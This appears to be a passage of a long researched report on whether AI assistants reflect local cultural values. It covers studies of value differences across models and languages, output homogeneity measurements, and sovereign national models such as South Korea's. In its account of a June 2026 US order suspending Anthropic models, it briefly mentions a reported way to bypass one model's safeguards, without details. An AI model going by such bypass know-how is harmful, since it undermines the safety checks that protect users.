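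The two countries' averages still differ in the expected direction on five dimensions and are almost identical on uncertainty avoidance. But on every dimension except individualism, the two models from each country differ more from each other than the country averages do. DeepSeek-R1 rejects unequal power more firmly than GPT-4.1 does, and it is the most indulgent of the four models. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may reflect a different side of Chinese culture, or that its developer had international users in mind.

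With two models per country, the effect of the country is hard to separate from that of the company. The labels are also uncertain. The people who checked a sample of them came from the United States and Europe and often disagreed, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations. Plum and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Karinshak and colleagues, which used a different set of values and also found some systematic differences between American and Chinese models. A model's country of origin therefore probably has some influence, but a buyer who knew only that could predict little about how the model would advise Ji-woo.

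Negru and colleagues suspect that the differences come from fine-tuning, because they think developers are unlikely to manipulate web text on a large scale. But Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Cultural (In)Competence*. When DeepSeek built an earlier model, it filtered out training text that reflected specifically American views, and the model then did worse on tests of American values.

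Changing the language of the prompt made no statistically significant difference for most models and dimensions. GPT-4.1 was an exception, with its score for long-term orientation rising from 0.18 in English to 0.64 in Chinese. Negru and colleagues find the general stability worrying because it suggests that a model has one set of values for all its users.

### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyzed 309,815 real conversations and reached a different conclusion about language. The researchers sampled about 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and 20 languages, using only requests with no single right answer. They grouped 3,307 values from an earlier study, such as "encouragement" and "accuracy", into 339. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation.

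The researchers used a statistical method to find values that tend to occur together. For example, answers with a lot of encouragement often also had positive framing but put less emphasis on accuracy. The researchers could therefore place each answer on a scale from warmth to rigour. They built four such scales, which together accounted for 15% of the variation in Claude's values. They also adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

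Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and praised people's ideas more often. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Anthropic did not choose these differences and doesn't yet know what in the training data caused them.

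Claude labelled its own answers, so any tendency to mistake ordinary Hindi courtesy for warmth would distort the result. The adjustments may also have missed differences between the people who write in each language. Still, the labels seem to reflect real traits, since they matched what users and Anthropic's staff had already noticed about the company's models. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly towards deference and brevity, while its successor, Opus 4.7, leaned towards caution and depth. A new release can therefore change the values an assistant expresses in every language at once.

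The findings of Anthropic and of Negru and colleagues can both be right, because they measured different things. Negru and colleagues recorded whether a model agreed with a statement, while Anthropic recorded how Claude treated the user. Ji-woo might get the same recommendation in Korean and English but more comfort in one language and more questions about her father's condition in the other. Anthropic also had about 15,000 conversations per language, enough to detect small shifts. Negru and colleagues had only 24 statements on long-term orientation and 116 on individualism, so they could easily have missed a modest change. They also tested only two languages and used different models from Anthropic's.

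These differences in method leave open how language affects the values models state. In an earlier study, Didenko and colleagues asked six models questions in five languages, based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Changing the language often changed the answers more than changing the model did.

Changing the language of a prompt can also change a model's answers without making them more typical of that language's culture. Spliethöver and colleagues asked models whether people in a given country would recognise a statement as a stereotype. When the country was the United States, a model from the French company Mistral correctly rejected 42% of the stereotypes unfamiliar there when instructed in Chinese, but only 21% when instructed in English.

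### Values in a concrete decision

Re³Culture, a data set released in October 2026, compares people's general values with their judgements about particular problems. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants first filled in questionnaires, including one that measures ten basic values such as tradition, security and self-direction. They then chose realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote an answer, once for their own view and once for what they thought their community expected.

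The questionnaires predicted these priorities poorly. When a participant ranked one value above another in a concrete case, the questionnaire got the order right about 53% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Participants mostly chose the values they ranked from a supplied list, and the researchers used an AI model to match those values to the ten basic ones. Errors in the matching may have lowered the figure. But priorities also changed with the subject. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction on questions of law and rights, but three times as much weight to self-direction as to conformity on personal life choices. Ji-woo might rate independence highly on a questionnaire and still put duty first when the question is about her father.

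The same answer can also rest on different values. One participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, the first for the sake of accuracy and the second for public safety and social order. Two assistants might both recommend the care home, one to protect Ji-woo's health and the other to protect her father. If a new gas alarm made it safe for him to stay at home, only the first would still recommend the care home. A test that records only the original recommendation would give both assistants the same result.

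This is a problem for fine-tuning on people's ratings. Yao and colleagues examined feedback from 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects, in which users explained why they preferred one answer to another. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual content. A company that asked thousands of Koreans to rate answers would learn much more about what they find useful than about their values, such as what they think a daughter owes her father.

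### General, regional and culture-tuned models

Yao and colleagues also tested how closely three kinds of model could match the values of the four communities:

- nine general models, including versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi
- five models that developers had built or adapted for Japan, South Korea or Southeast Asia
- 22 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, each of which the researchers had fine-tuned for one of the four countries on between 222 and 2,060 examples.

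Models that answered without playing a role matched the communities poorly. Telling them to answer as a member of the culture brought all three kinds of model closer on the basic-values questionnaire, but a random sample of community members was still much closer to the full community. Neither developing a model regionally nor fine-tuning it closed the gap. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) similarly finds that even regional models lack cultural alignment.

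Role-play also improved models' results on Hofstede's questionnaire, but it didn't consistently improve their priorities on concrete questions. So a developer could improve an assistant's survey results without improving its advice to Ji-woo.

The choice of training examples may explain part of the failure. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey data, they kept only each country's most common answer to each question, which removed any disagreement. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on the World Values Survey made models for different cultures more alike and damaged their factual knowledge. These findings are a warning for Tapestry, whose member countries are supposed to tune a shared model to their own cultures. Richer data might still give better results, since some of the training sets Yao and colleagues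 compared had only a few hundred examples.

The models also represented some members of a community better than others. When they played a local role, they matched adults under 45 more closely than older adults, so Ji-woo and her father are both in the group that was represented less well. In Singapore, the models matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Almost everywhere, they were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves wanted.

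### A country that disagrees with itself

National averages hide a lot of disagreement. On the basic-values questionnaire, which Yao and colleagues scored from 0 to 5, the average gap between demographic groups within one culture was 0.306 points, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Small groups give less precise averages, which inflates the within-culture gap, but sample size wasn't the whole cause. Random subsets of a community matched the whole more closely than groups of one age, sex, region or ethnicity did. A company that learned "Korean values" from students in Seoul would therefore build an assistant that reflects those students better than it reflects Koreans in general.

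An average can even describe a position that hardly anyone holds. Didenko and colleagues' earlier study found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, made strongly individualist choices in some scenarios and strongly collectivist ones in others, so their average scores would have made them look moderate. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) avoids part of this problem in the human data by comparing models with European Social Survey respondents from different social backgrounds.

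"Local values" could mean what most people in a country privately believe, or what they think others expect of them. These can differ because people take time to notice when others' views change. Suppose most South Koreans have come to accept care homes but believe their neighbours haven't. An assistant that follows perceived expectations would warn Ji-woo about disapproval that has mostly gone. Repeating the warning to thousands of families could help preserve the old norm. A government may also define local values as whatever it declares them to be.

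Even a perfect survey of private beliefs wouldn't determine how the assistant should answer. If 60% of South Koreans would approve of Ji-woo's father moving into a home and 40% wouldn't, an assistant that always follows the majority would give everyone in her position the same advice, which would never reflect the minority's view. Yao and colleagues define cultural alignment as matching the whole distribution of a community's judgements. An assistant could do that by recommending the home to a random 60% of those who ask, but then the advice Ji-woo gets would depend on chance.

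The assistant could instead explain why Korean families disagree and ask what her father wants. This is internal pluralism on a small scale, and probably the best answer for most people, though some will want a plain recommendation. External pluralism would give Ji-woo a choice between assistants, such as one from a Buddhist charity and one from an association of family carers. A single national assistant doesn't provide that choice, no matter how Korean its values are. To represent local values, a country needs variety among its own assistants as well as alternatives to foreign ones.

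### Values that should not vary

Universalists object that some values should be the same everywhere, whatever local surveys find. Suppose Ji-woo's relatives expect her to give up her job while her brother keeps his, or want to move her father without asking him. An assistant that reflects those expectations would favour the family members who already have the most influence. On this view, her father's right to be consulted doesn't depend on how many of his neighbours believe in it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is based on the same idea.

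The objection also applies to the tests. If most people in a country despise a minority, an assistant that expresses the same contempt will match the national survey more closely than one that treats everyone with respect, and will therefore score higher on cultural alignment. The score measures how closely an assistant matches a population, and whether it should match that population needs a separate argument.

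A pluralist can accept a minimum set of protections and still argue that it leaves most decisions open. Ji-woo's father can keep his dignity in a good care home or in her spare room, and decent people in Seoul and Stockholm may choose differently. Nearly everyone cares about both safety and independence, so these people may agree on every value involved and disagree only about which should come first. Re³Culture suggests that such priorities depend on the situation, so a universal list of values wouldn't settle them.

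Pluralists also ask who writes the list. When a Californian company decides that personal freedom normally outweighs duty to parents, it may mistake a local custom for a universal truth. Universalists can fairly answer that an idea isn't wrong because Californians hold it. But a company that makes the idea the default for hundreds of millions of people still owes them a justification, because being the default doesn't make it right.

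The two sides might agree on how Claude's answers should vary by language. Tone can follow local custom, but every user should get any warning that matters to their decision. More courtesy in Hindi than in Russian is probably harmless and may be what Hindi speakers prefer. Anthropic gives a more worrying example, in which two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. If the plan has a serious flaw, both of them need to know.

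A universalist who thinks that every assistant should respect the father's right to be consulted still has a good reason to want several companies building assistants. A company can misapply a universal value or abandon it under pressure from a government, and users are more likely to find out if they have an independent alternative.

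## Whether more assistants means more varied answers

Suppose a hundred owners, such as newspapers, universities, churches and trade unions, each download the same open base model and fine-tune it into an assistant. LeCun's plan would produce something like this. No owner could stop the others from speaking, so power would be dispersed. But if all hundred assistants gave a user nearly the same answer to a question, she would learn little more than she would from one.

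Output homogeneity is the degree to which different models, or repeated runs of one model, give similar answers to the same open question. It is a concern only where several good answers exist, since every assistant should name the same capital for Burkina Faso. A user gains nothing by asking a model again if it repeats itself, and little by switching to another model that gives similar answers.

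### Measuring similarity

The usual method converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines an arrow from a common starting point. The cosine similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For arrows of length 1, multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results gives the cosine.

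Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example in which three assistants write a metaphor about time.

| Assistant | Answer | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Time is a river | (1, 0) |
| B | Time is a stream | (0.96, 0.28) |
| C | Time is a thief | (0.6, 0.8) |

A and B have a similarity of 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 = 0.96. A and C score 0.60, and B and C score 0.80, so the average is 0.79. Someone who saw only that average might think all three assistants' answers contained the same idea, although C's contained a different one.

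Researchers therefore also sort answers into clusters, either with a program that groups nearby embeddings or by reading the answers and labelling their ideas. To summarise the result, they can calculate an effective number of ideas from the share *p* of answers that express each one:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

Ten answers split evenly between rivers and thieves have an effective number of 2.0 ideas. Eight rivers, one thief and one weaver have almost the same effective number, 1.9, but a user who draws two of those answers at random will get two rivers about 64% of the time. The effective number therefore means little without the share of the most common idea.

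### The Hivemind study and its re-evaluation

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and had each model answer each one 50 times, at settings that allow wide variation. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when advertising phone cases.

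In the study's most famous example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Plotted in two dimensions, the 1,250 answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-evaluated the evidence using 9,000 metaphors on 12 topics from 15 mostly newer models. They found more than two clusters in every topic. The two-dimensional plots had hidden the other clusters because they kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. Time was also one of the least varied topics.

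The claim of two clusters is wrong, but the corrected picture isn't much more varied, because one idea dominates. A language model labelled the metaphors for time in the 750 new answers and found 37 different ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Much of the variety came from a few models that offered several metaphors per answer, and among answers that used just one, the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues also labelled 2,150 answers that the original team had collected from 43 models. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of those and weaving in 3.3%.

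The second criticism is of how Jiang and colleagues put their scores in context. They compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. They describe this as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline, but it makes 0.8 look extraordinary. Two sensible answers to the same request will always score far higher than unrelated answers because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river and a thief. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in one of the original tests. Models do converge, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

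*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any judgment that models agree too much depends on how often independent models would agree, and on which models and questions the researcher includes. For example, two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

People have also compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so it makes sense to compare assistants' answers to open questions with people's. The Hivemind study included no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

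### Models compared with people

Two studies from October 2026 avoided this by using existing human answers. For *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) took 390 requests in 13 languages from a public collection, where each request had about three answers written by volunteers. They had 23 open-weight models answer every request 50 times.

| Pair of answers to the same request | Average similarity |
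|---|---|
| One model, asked twice | 0.86 |
| Two different models | 0.75 |
| Two different people | 0.66 |

Repeated output from one model varied less than writing by different people, and switching models closed about half of that gap. More assistants therefore add variety, but less than the same number of human authors would. Pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people in every language except Basque.

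One model's answers varied less than people's, and the gap was larger in languages that the model handled well, as measured by its translations from English. The gap was not reliably predicted by how much text a language has online, how many tokens it needs or how complex its grammar is. This is a problem for anyone who wants assistants to be both fluent and varied, because an assistant with better Basque may also write more predictable Basque. The study can't show that competence causes the loss of variety. Some small models also produced gibberish in Japanese and Basque, which counts as variety, but the link remained when Davey and colleagues excluded cases where a model often failed to answer in the right language. Ten of the 13 languages are European and none is from South Asia, so the result may not hold for Marathi.

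For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. The survey began in July 2026 with 44 models and had grown to 105 by October. Each model received 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", and answered each one eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked just to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly agreed on the second most common. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

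For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students surveyed around 2004. The top answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average, compared with 36% of the students' first responses, even though the students were a fairly uniform group. The biggest exception was "a country". Two-thirds of the students named the United States, but it appeared in two of the models' 820 answers, with the rest divided among Japan, France, Canada and others. The students' answers reflected where they lived, which is roughly what LeCun wants from local assistants.

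Asking models to be original makes their answers only a little more varied. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

### Political and moral views

Assistants can share a preference for oaks without harming democracy. They can also agree or disagree on issues such as immigration regardless of how similar their metaphors and styles are. Similar opinions would be a greater threat to LeCun's argument, and there is much less research on them.

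The most direct test, Barmettler's (2026) *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that 184 members of the Swiss parliament had answered before the 2023 election. All the models fell in a narrow region left of the parliament's centre, with no detectable difference between American and Chinese models or between open and closed ones. The leading models from 19 families scored 92.3 out of 100 for agreement with one another, compared with 88.6 for politicians from the same party.

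The models were less alike when Barmettler gave eight of them official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or no. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 98% of the votes and Grok in 60%, though the models may have memorized some of the results in training. Grok voted yes only 6% of the time and the French model Mistral 17%, while most of the others were close to half. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have been biased against change rather than toward a political outlook. Mistral also gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on only half of the votes. A user who asked several assistants would therefore get some disagreement, but not the kind she would get from several political parties.

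Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to ordinary requests for advice and information. The answers expressed different values on the two Inglehart–Welzel scales, and people's choices in every country were spread widely across them. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

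The models could express the missing values when asked for variety. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in 15% of cases, compared with 60% when they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values. A single model instructed in this way also produced better material for teaching other models about varied preferences than ordinary samples from 21 models. In this experiment, internal pluralism therefore produced more variety of values than external pluralism, but it lasts only as long as the model's owner wants it to.

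Other studies find more disagreement between models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found that models' moral assessments differed by the region of the developer and the language of the question, and that Chinese models for the home market differed from those with an international focus. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models agreed on several political topics and split on others, and that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair with the same position on every issue. But every model reversed at least one position when the researchers reworded the question, so some of the differences between models may be noise. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), however, found similar left-leaning positions in all six models it tested.

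The leading models probably differ less than the public does on general political principles, but they may differ a good deal on concrete decisions and on subjects where American and Chinese developers have different interests. These studies mostly tested well-known models with short, forced answers, so they provide little evidence of what a newspaper's assistant and a trade union's assistant would tell someone about a strike.

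The information assistants leave out may matter as much as the opinions they express. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that models agree more than human readers do about what is important in a text. If so, several assistants might leave the same points out of their summaries of a court judgment.

### Why models resemble one another

Most developers train their base models on much the same web text, and some evidence suggests that the similarity between assistants' answers begins there. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a small Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in their test. The model still clearly favoured particular metaphors for four of the five topics, including the river for time. The researchers then added the example "Time is a sandwich", with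 a short explanation, to the training data. The fine-tuned model did not adopt the new metaphor and chose the river 48% of the time. The example had to be repeated five to seven times before the model adopted it, whereas one example was enough to strengthen a metaphor that the model already favoured.

Base models showed the same habits without any fine-tuning when Fortier and colleagues began the text with "Sure! Happy to help." But the most common metaphor differed between models. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of cases, while OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen3 mostly compared it to a thief. For a new local supplier, this suggests that a few thousand examples of local writing will more easily bring out what the base model already contains than add to it. Adding new ideas takes either much repetition or a base model trained on different text. The experiments covered only metaphors and small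 models, so large-scale fine-tuning might do better.

Training on other models' output is another likely cause. A start-up can save money by having a leading assistant write its training examples instead of paying people, but the new assistant then learns the leading one's habits. Parikh traced "serendipity" through the stages of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish their training data. The base model never picked the word in 199 attempts, and the version fine-tuned on examples picked it 14% of the time. In part of the fine-tuning data, an artificial random-word tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This doesn't prove where the habit came from, but it shows how a habit like this could spread. A local supplier has more control over this cause than over the others because it can pay local people to write its examples, though that costs more.

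Similar preference training can also narrow the range. People usually rate answers that a model has written, and they can't prefer an answer that nobody shows them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, but if all the answers on offer are secular, the ratings will never reveal this. A supplier in Senegal could recruit thousands of Senegalese raters and still learn little about their values unless it also varied the answers.

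The base model affects even the reward model, which developers train to predict people's ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model rated versions of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. A supplier that chooses a base model only by price and test scores is therefore also choosing values without noticing.

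Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes, but Parikh's results suggest that they work together. Open base models already ranked the most common of the survey's leading answers first in 56% to 68% of categories, but fine-tuning on examples made the models give that answer much more often.

### A hundred owners and one base model

The hundred assistants could still differ, because each owner would write its own instructions, choose what to retrieve and decide which subjects to refuse. The church's assistant could answer a grieving user with a psalm, and the union's could explain the right to bereavement leave. A minister who wanted to hide a new scandal would have to deal with a hundred owners, which is the protection described in the capture model.

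Training after the base stage can also change a model considerably. DeepSeek built two of the models in Parikh's survey, V3-0324 and V3.2, on the same base model. V3-0324 was among the more conventional of the 105 models, while V3.2 was the third most unusual. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Much of the difference came from greater randomness in V3.2's word choice. DeepSeek also had far more money and expertise than a local newspaper. Still, the example shows that assistants built on the same base can give different answers.

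The assistants would be most alike on subjects their owners hadn't thought about. The union would work hard on its assistant's answers about strikes and pensions, but it would probably leave the causes of the First World War to the base model, as would the church and the newspaper. Any gap in the base model's knowledge would reappear in all hundred assistants except those whose owners noticed and filled it.

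Mullainathan and Shleifer's conscientious reader learned the truth from two newspapers because the newspapers left out different facts. The hundred assistants would often leave out the same facts, and building them on several base models would help only if those models had been trained on different text. A shared error would be worse than a shared gap, because a careful user who compared assistants would take their agreement as confirmation.

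## Assistants built by a single country

A country could train its own base model on different text, drawn from its books, newspapers and archives. The country would also have an assistant that no foreign company or government could withdraw.

A national model, often called a "sovereign" model, is one that a country's own institutions develop and present as an alternative to foreign ones. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues at Seoul National University (2025) found no agreed definition of "sovereign" model in academic papers. They then reviewed how policy reports, company memos and interviews use the term, and identified three features: domestic institutions do most of the development, usually with public money or as part of a government plan; the training data reflect the country's languages and values; and the developers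 present the model as an alternative to the dominant, mainly English ones. China's Qwen and France's Mistral both meet this definition, though they are foreign models in other countries that use them.

### Three degrees of independence

A national model can still depend heavily on foreign developers' work. The most independent method is to start from random parameters and train on text that domestic developers choose. South Korea has been trying this since June 2025 through a government tournament. Five teams received public support, and judges were to eliminate the weaker ones about every six months. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis for investors, puts the total public budget at about $350 million. In the first round, the government spent about $45 million on data, mostly by paying Korean companies for books, news articles and broadcasts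 that all the teams could use. A web crawl would miss much of that material. SK Telecom's second-round entry, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters (안 and 서, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*, 2026).

The government enforces independence strictly. In January 2026 it disqualified Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search portal, for using ready-made encoders from Alibaba's Qwen. These separate modules turn images, video and sound into numbers the language model can use, Digital Today explains. Their open licence allowed this, but the rules required teams to train their models from newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). A vice minister compared reusing existing weights to "free-riding" on somebody else's learning, Bizhankook reports. The rule makes sense as a test of engineering skill, but it matters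 less for what an assistant tells people, since a borrowed image encoder has little influence on how a model describes a strike or a war.

A cheaper method is to further train a foreign open-weight model. The Thai company SCBX made its Typhoon model by training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on Thai text, and AI Sweden did the same for the Nordic languages. Most South Korean developers also start from a foreign base. They published 1,845 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in the first eight months of 2026, according to *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (Lee, 2026). Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them, American models for 35.9% and Korean ones for 14.9%. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. Many of these models are probably small experiments, so the figures reflect developers' preferences better than the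 public's.

The least independent method is to run a foreign company's model at home under a local name. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax, as Gordon (2026) reports in *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice*. If Humain runs the model on computers in Saudi Arabia, users' questions can stay in the country, but the people who know how to build the next version work for MiniMax. Under the Seoul researchers' definition, which requires mostly domestic development, the model would hardly count as national.

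### What a foreign base leaves outside a country's control

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model keeps its copy but has no say over the next version. The developer can release that version under stricter terms. Kan and colleagues give the example of China's Moonshot, which requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering Kimi K3. The developer can also stop releasing open models, and countries that relied on its models would then fall further behind each year.

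An industry official told Lee that tension between the United States and China could also lead to sanctions on one country's models, which would disrupt companies that had built services on them. A company that uses both Qwen and Alibaba's cloud computing will find it harder to leave Alibaba.

Losing access to new versions does limited harm to an assistant that informs the public. A model from 2026 that can search current newspapers could still answer questions about the news in 2028, even if it was bad at programming by then-current standards. The country's dependence on the original training text lasts longer, because it can't change that text.

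South Korean companies worry more about privacy. In a survey of 102 small and medium-sized firms, 80.2% named data leaks as a concern about Chinese models. A firm that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't have to send its customers' questions to Alibaba, so the concern applies mainly to models used over the internet.

Even a model trained from scratch relies on foreign suppliers. The Korean teams train on Nvidia chips, and Kan and colleagues point out that South Korea can pay for land, power and buildings but can't yet make competitive chips. If the US government restricted chip sales, the existing Korean models would keep working on installed chips, but their successors would be at risk.

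### The shutdown of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply, so Americans lost access too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

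The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and the company considered the bypass minor. The government first let trusted cyber defenders return to Mythos 5, as Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to watch for and address security problems, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

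The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A student in Lisbon who used Fable 5 for history homework could have switched to an older Claude model or to ChatGPT within a minute. But the order showed that one government could withdraw an assistant from the whole world in an evening, and a similar order to several American companies would leave her far fewer substitutes. She would still have an assistant if any capable open-weight model, including a Chinese one, were running on a computer in Portugal. The episode is therefore a better argument for a country to keep a working model on its own computers than to train one from scratch.

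### The case for building one

Pak-Sun Ting, the founder of Votee AI in Hong Kong, told Gordon that AI has become so essential that "you don't want to be tethered to anybody else who can turn it off." His company makes a model for Cantonese, a language with around 80 million speakers. Hong Kong's schools, hospitals and police use Cantonese, but Ting says the AI revolution has happened in English and Mandarin. A government that already pays for teaching and medicine in a language has a reason to serve that language's speakers well, even if they would never be a profitable market for OpenAI.

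Ting also thinks governments can manage without the most powerful models. He says Votee trained its own model for about $250,000. A modest model may be enough for tasks like explaining a hospital letter, which are much of what a public service needs.

A national model can also be worth having even if few people use it. If a ministry could move its services to a domestic model, a foreign supplier would have to offer it a reasonable price and accept conditions on how its data is handled. The domestic model would only have to be good enough to make the threat of switching believable, even if it was worse than the foreign one.

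The engineers who build such a model are valuable too, because they can examine foreign models for gaps and train a replacement if the supply stops. The team can be small. South Korea's Motif Technologies has fewer than 30 employees and trained its Motif 3 model from scratch. Kan and colleagues estimate that it spent about $15 million on computing for the model, including experiments. That excludes salaries and data, but many governments could afford it. Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability, the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

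South Korea then eliminated Motif from the tournament. The ministry said Motif's model had done less well on usability and practical application. Kan and colleagues call the decision baffling and think Motif may now have to leave the country to find money and computing power. South Korea could then lose some of its best local skill, which the programme was meant to build up.

The government also began to doubt its plan. It had asked the teams to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, but by September 2026 it was considering a separate project to build something more powerful, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wanted to pursue both, arguing that industry often needs cheap, specialised models more than huge ones. His concern is that countries without the most advanced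 AI will fall far behind. That is an economic argument for putting the money into one strong model, whereas a check on informational power needs several models under different owners.

Supporters often make a cultural claim as well. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Huang has good commercial reasons to say so, since Nvidia sells the chips that every such project needs, but his claim can be tested.

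### How well national models know their own countries

Chae and colleagues tested ten models in six languages, using 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions in each. The questions came from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. The table compares five models designed for a particular country or region with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Questions about | Local or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o |
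|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |
| Norway | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.0% |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its home country's questions. But Naver's HyperClovaX did much better on the Korean questions than the large French and Chinese models, which scored 57.2% and 55.9%. Naver's focus on Korean text seems to have helped a great deal, though not enough to match GPT-4o.

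The Thai and Nordic models are far smaller than the leading ones, so their low scores partly reflect size. A fairer comparison is with Llama3-8B, the model both developers started from. It scored 47.1% on the Thai questions and 62.4% on the Norwegian ones, slightly higher than the versions with extra local training. That training did improve Typhoon's Thai, which native speakers rated 3.0 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 1.0 for Llama's. Like the Persian and Arabic adaptations described earlier, Typhoon seems to have gained command of the language without much added knowledge of the country.

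The human ratings also suggest that the best model depends on the task. Korean speakers thought GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions fitted Korean culture better than HyperClovaX's, by 4.8 to 4.3. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored higher, by 4.7 to 4.3. The raters didn't know which model had written each response, but there were only 15 of them for all six languages, so differences this small are only weak evidence.

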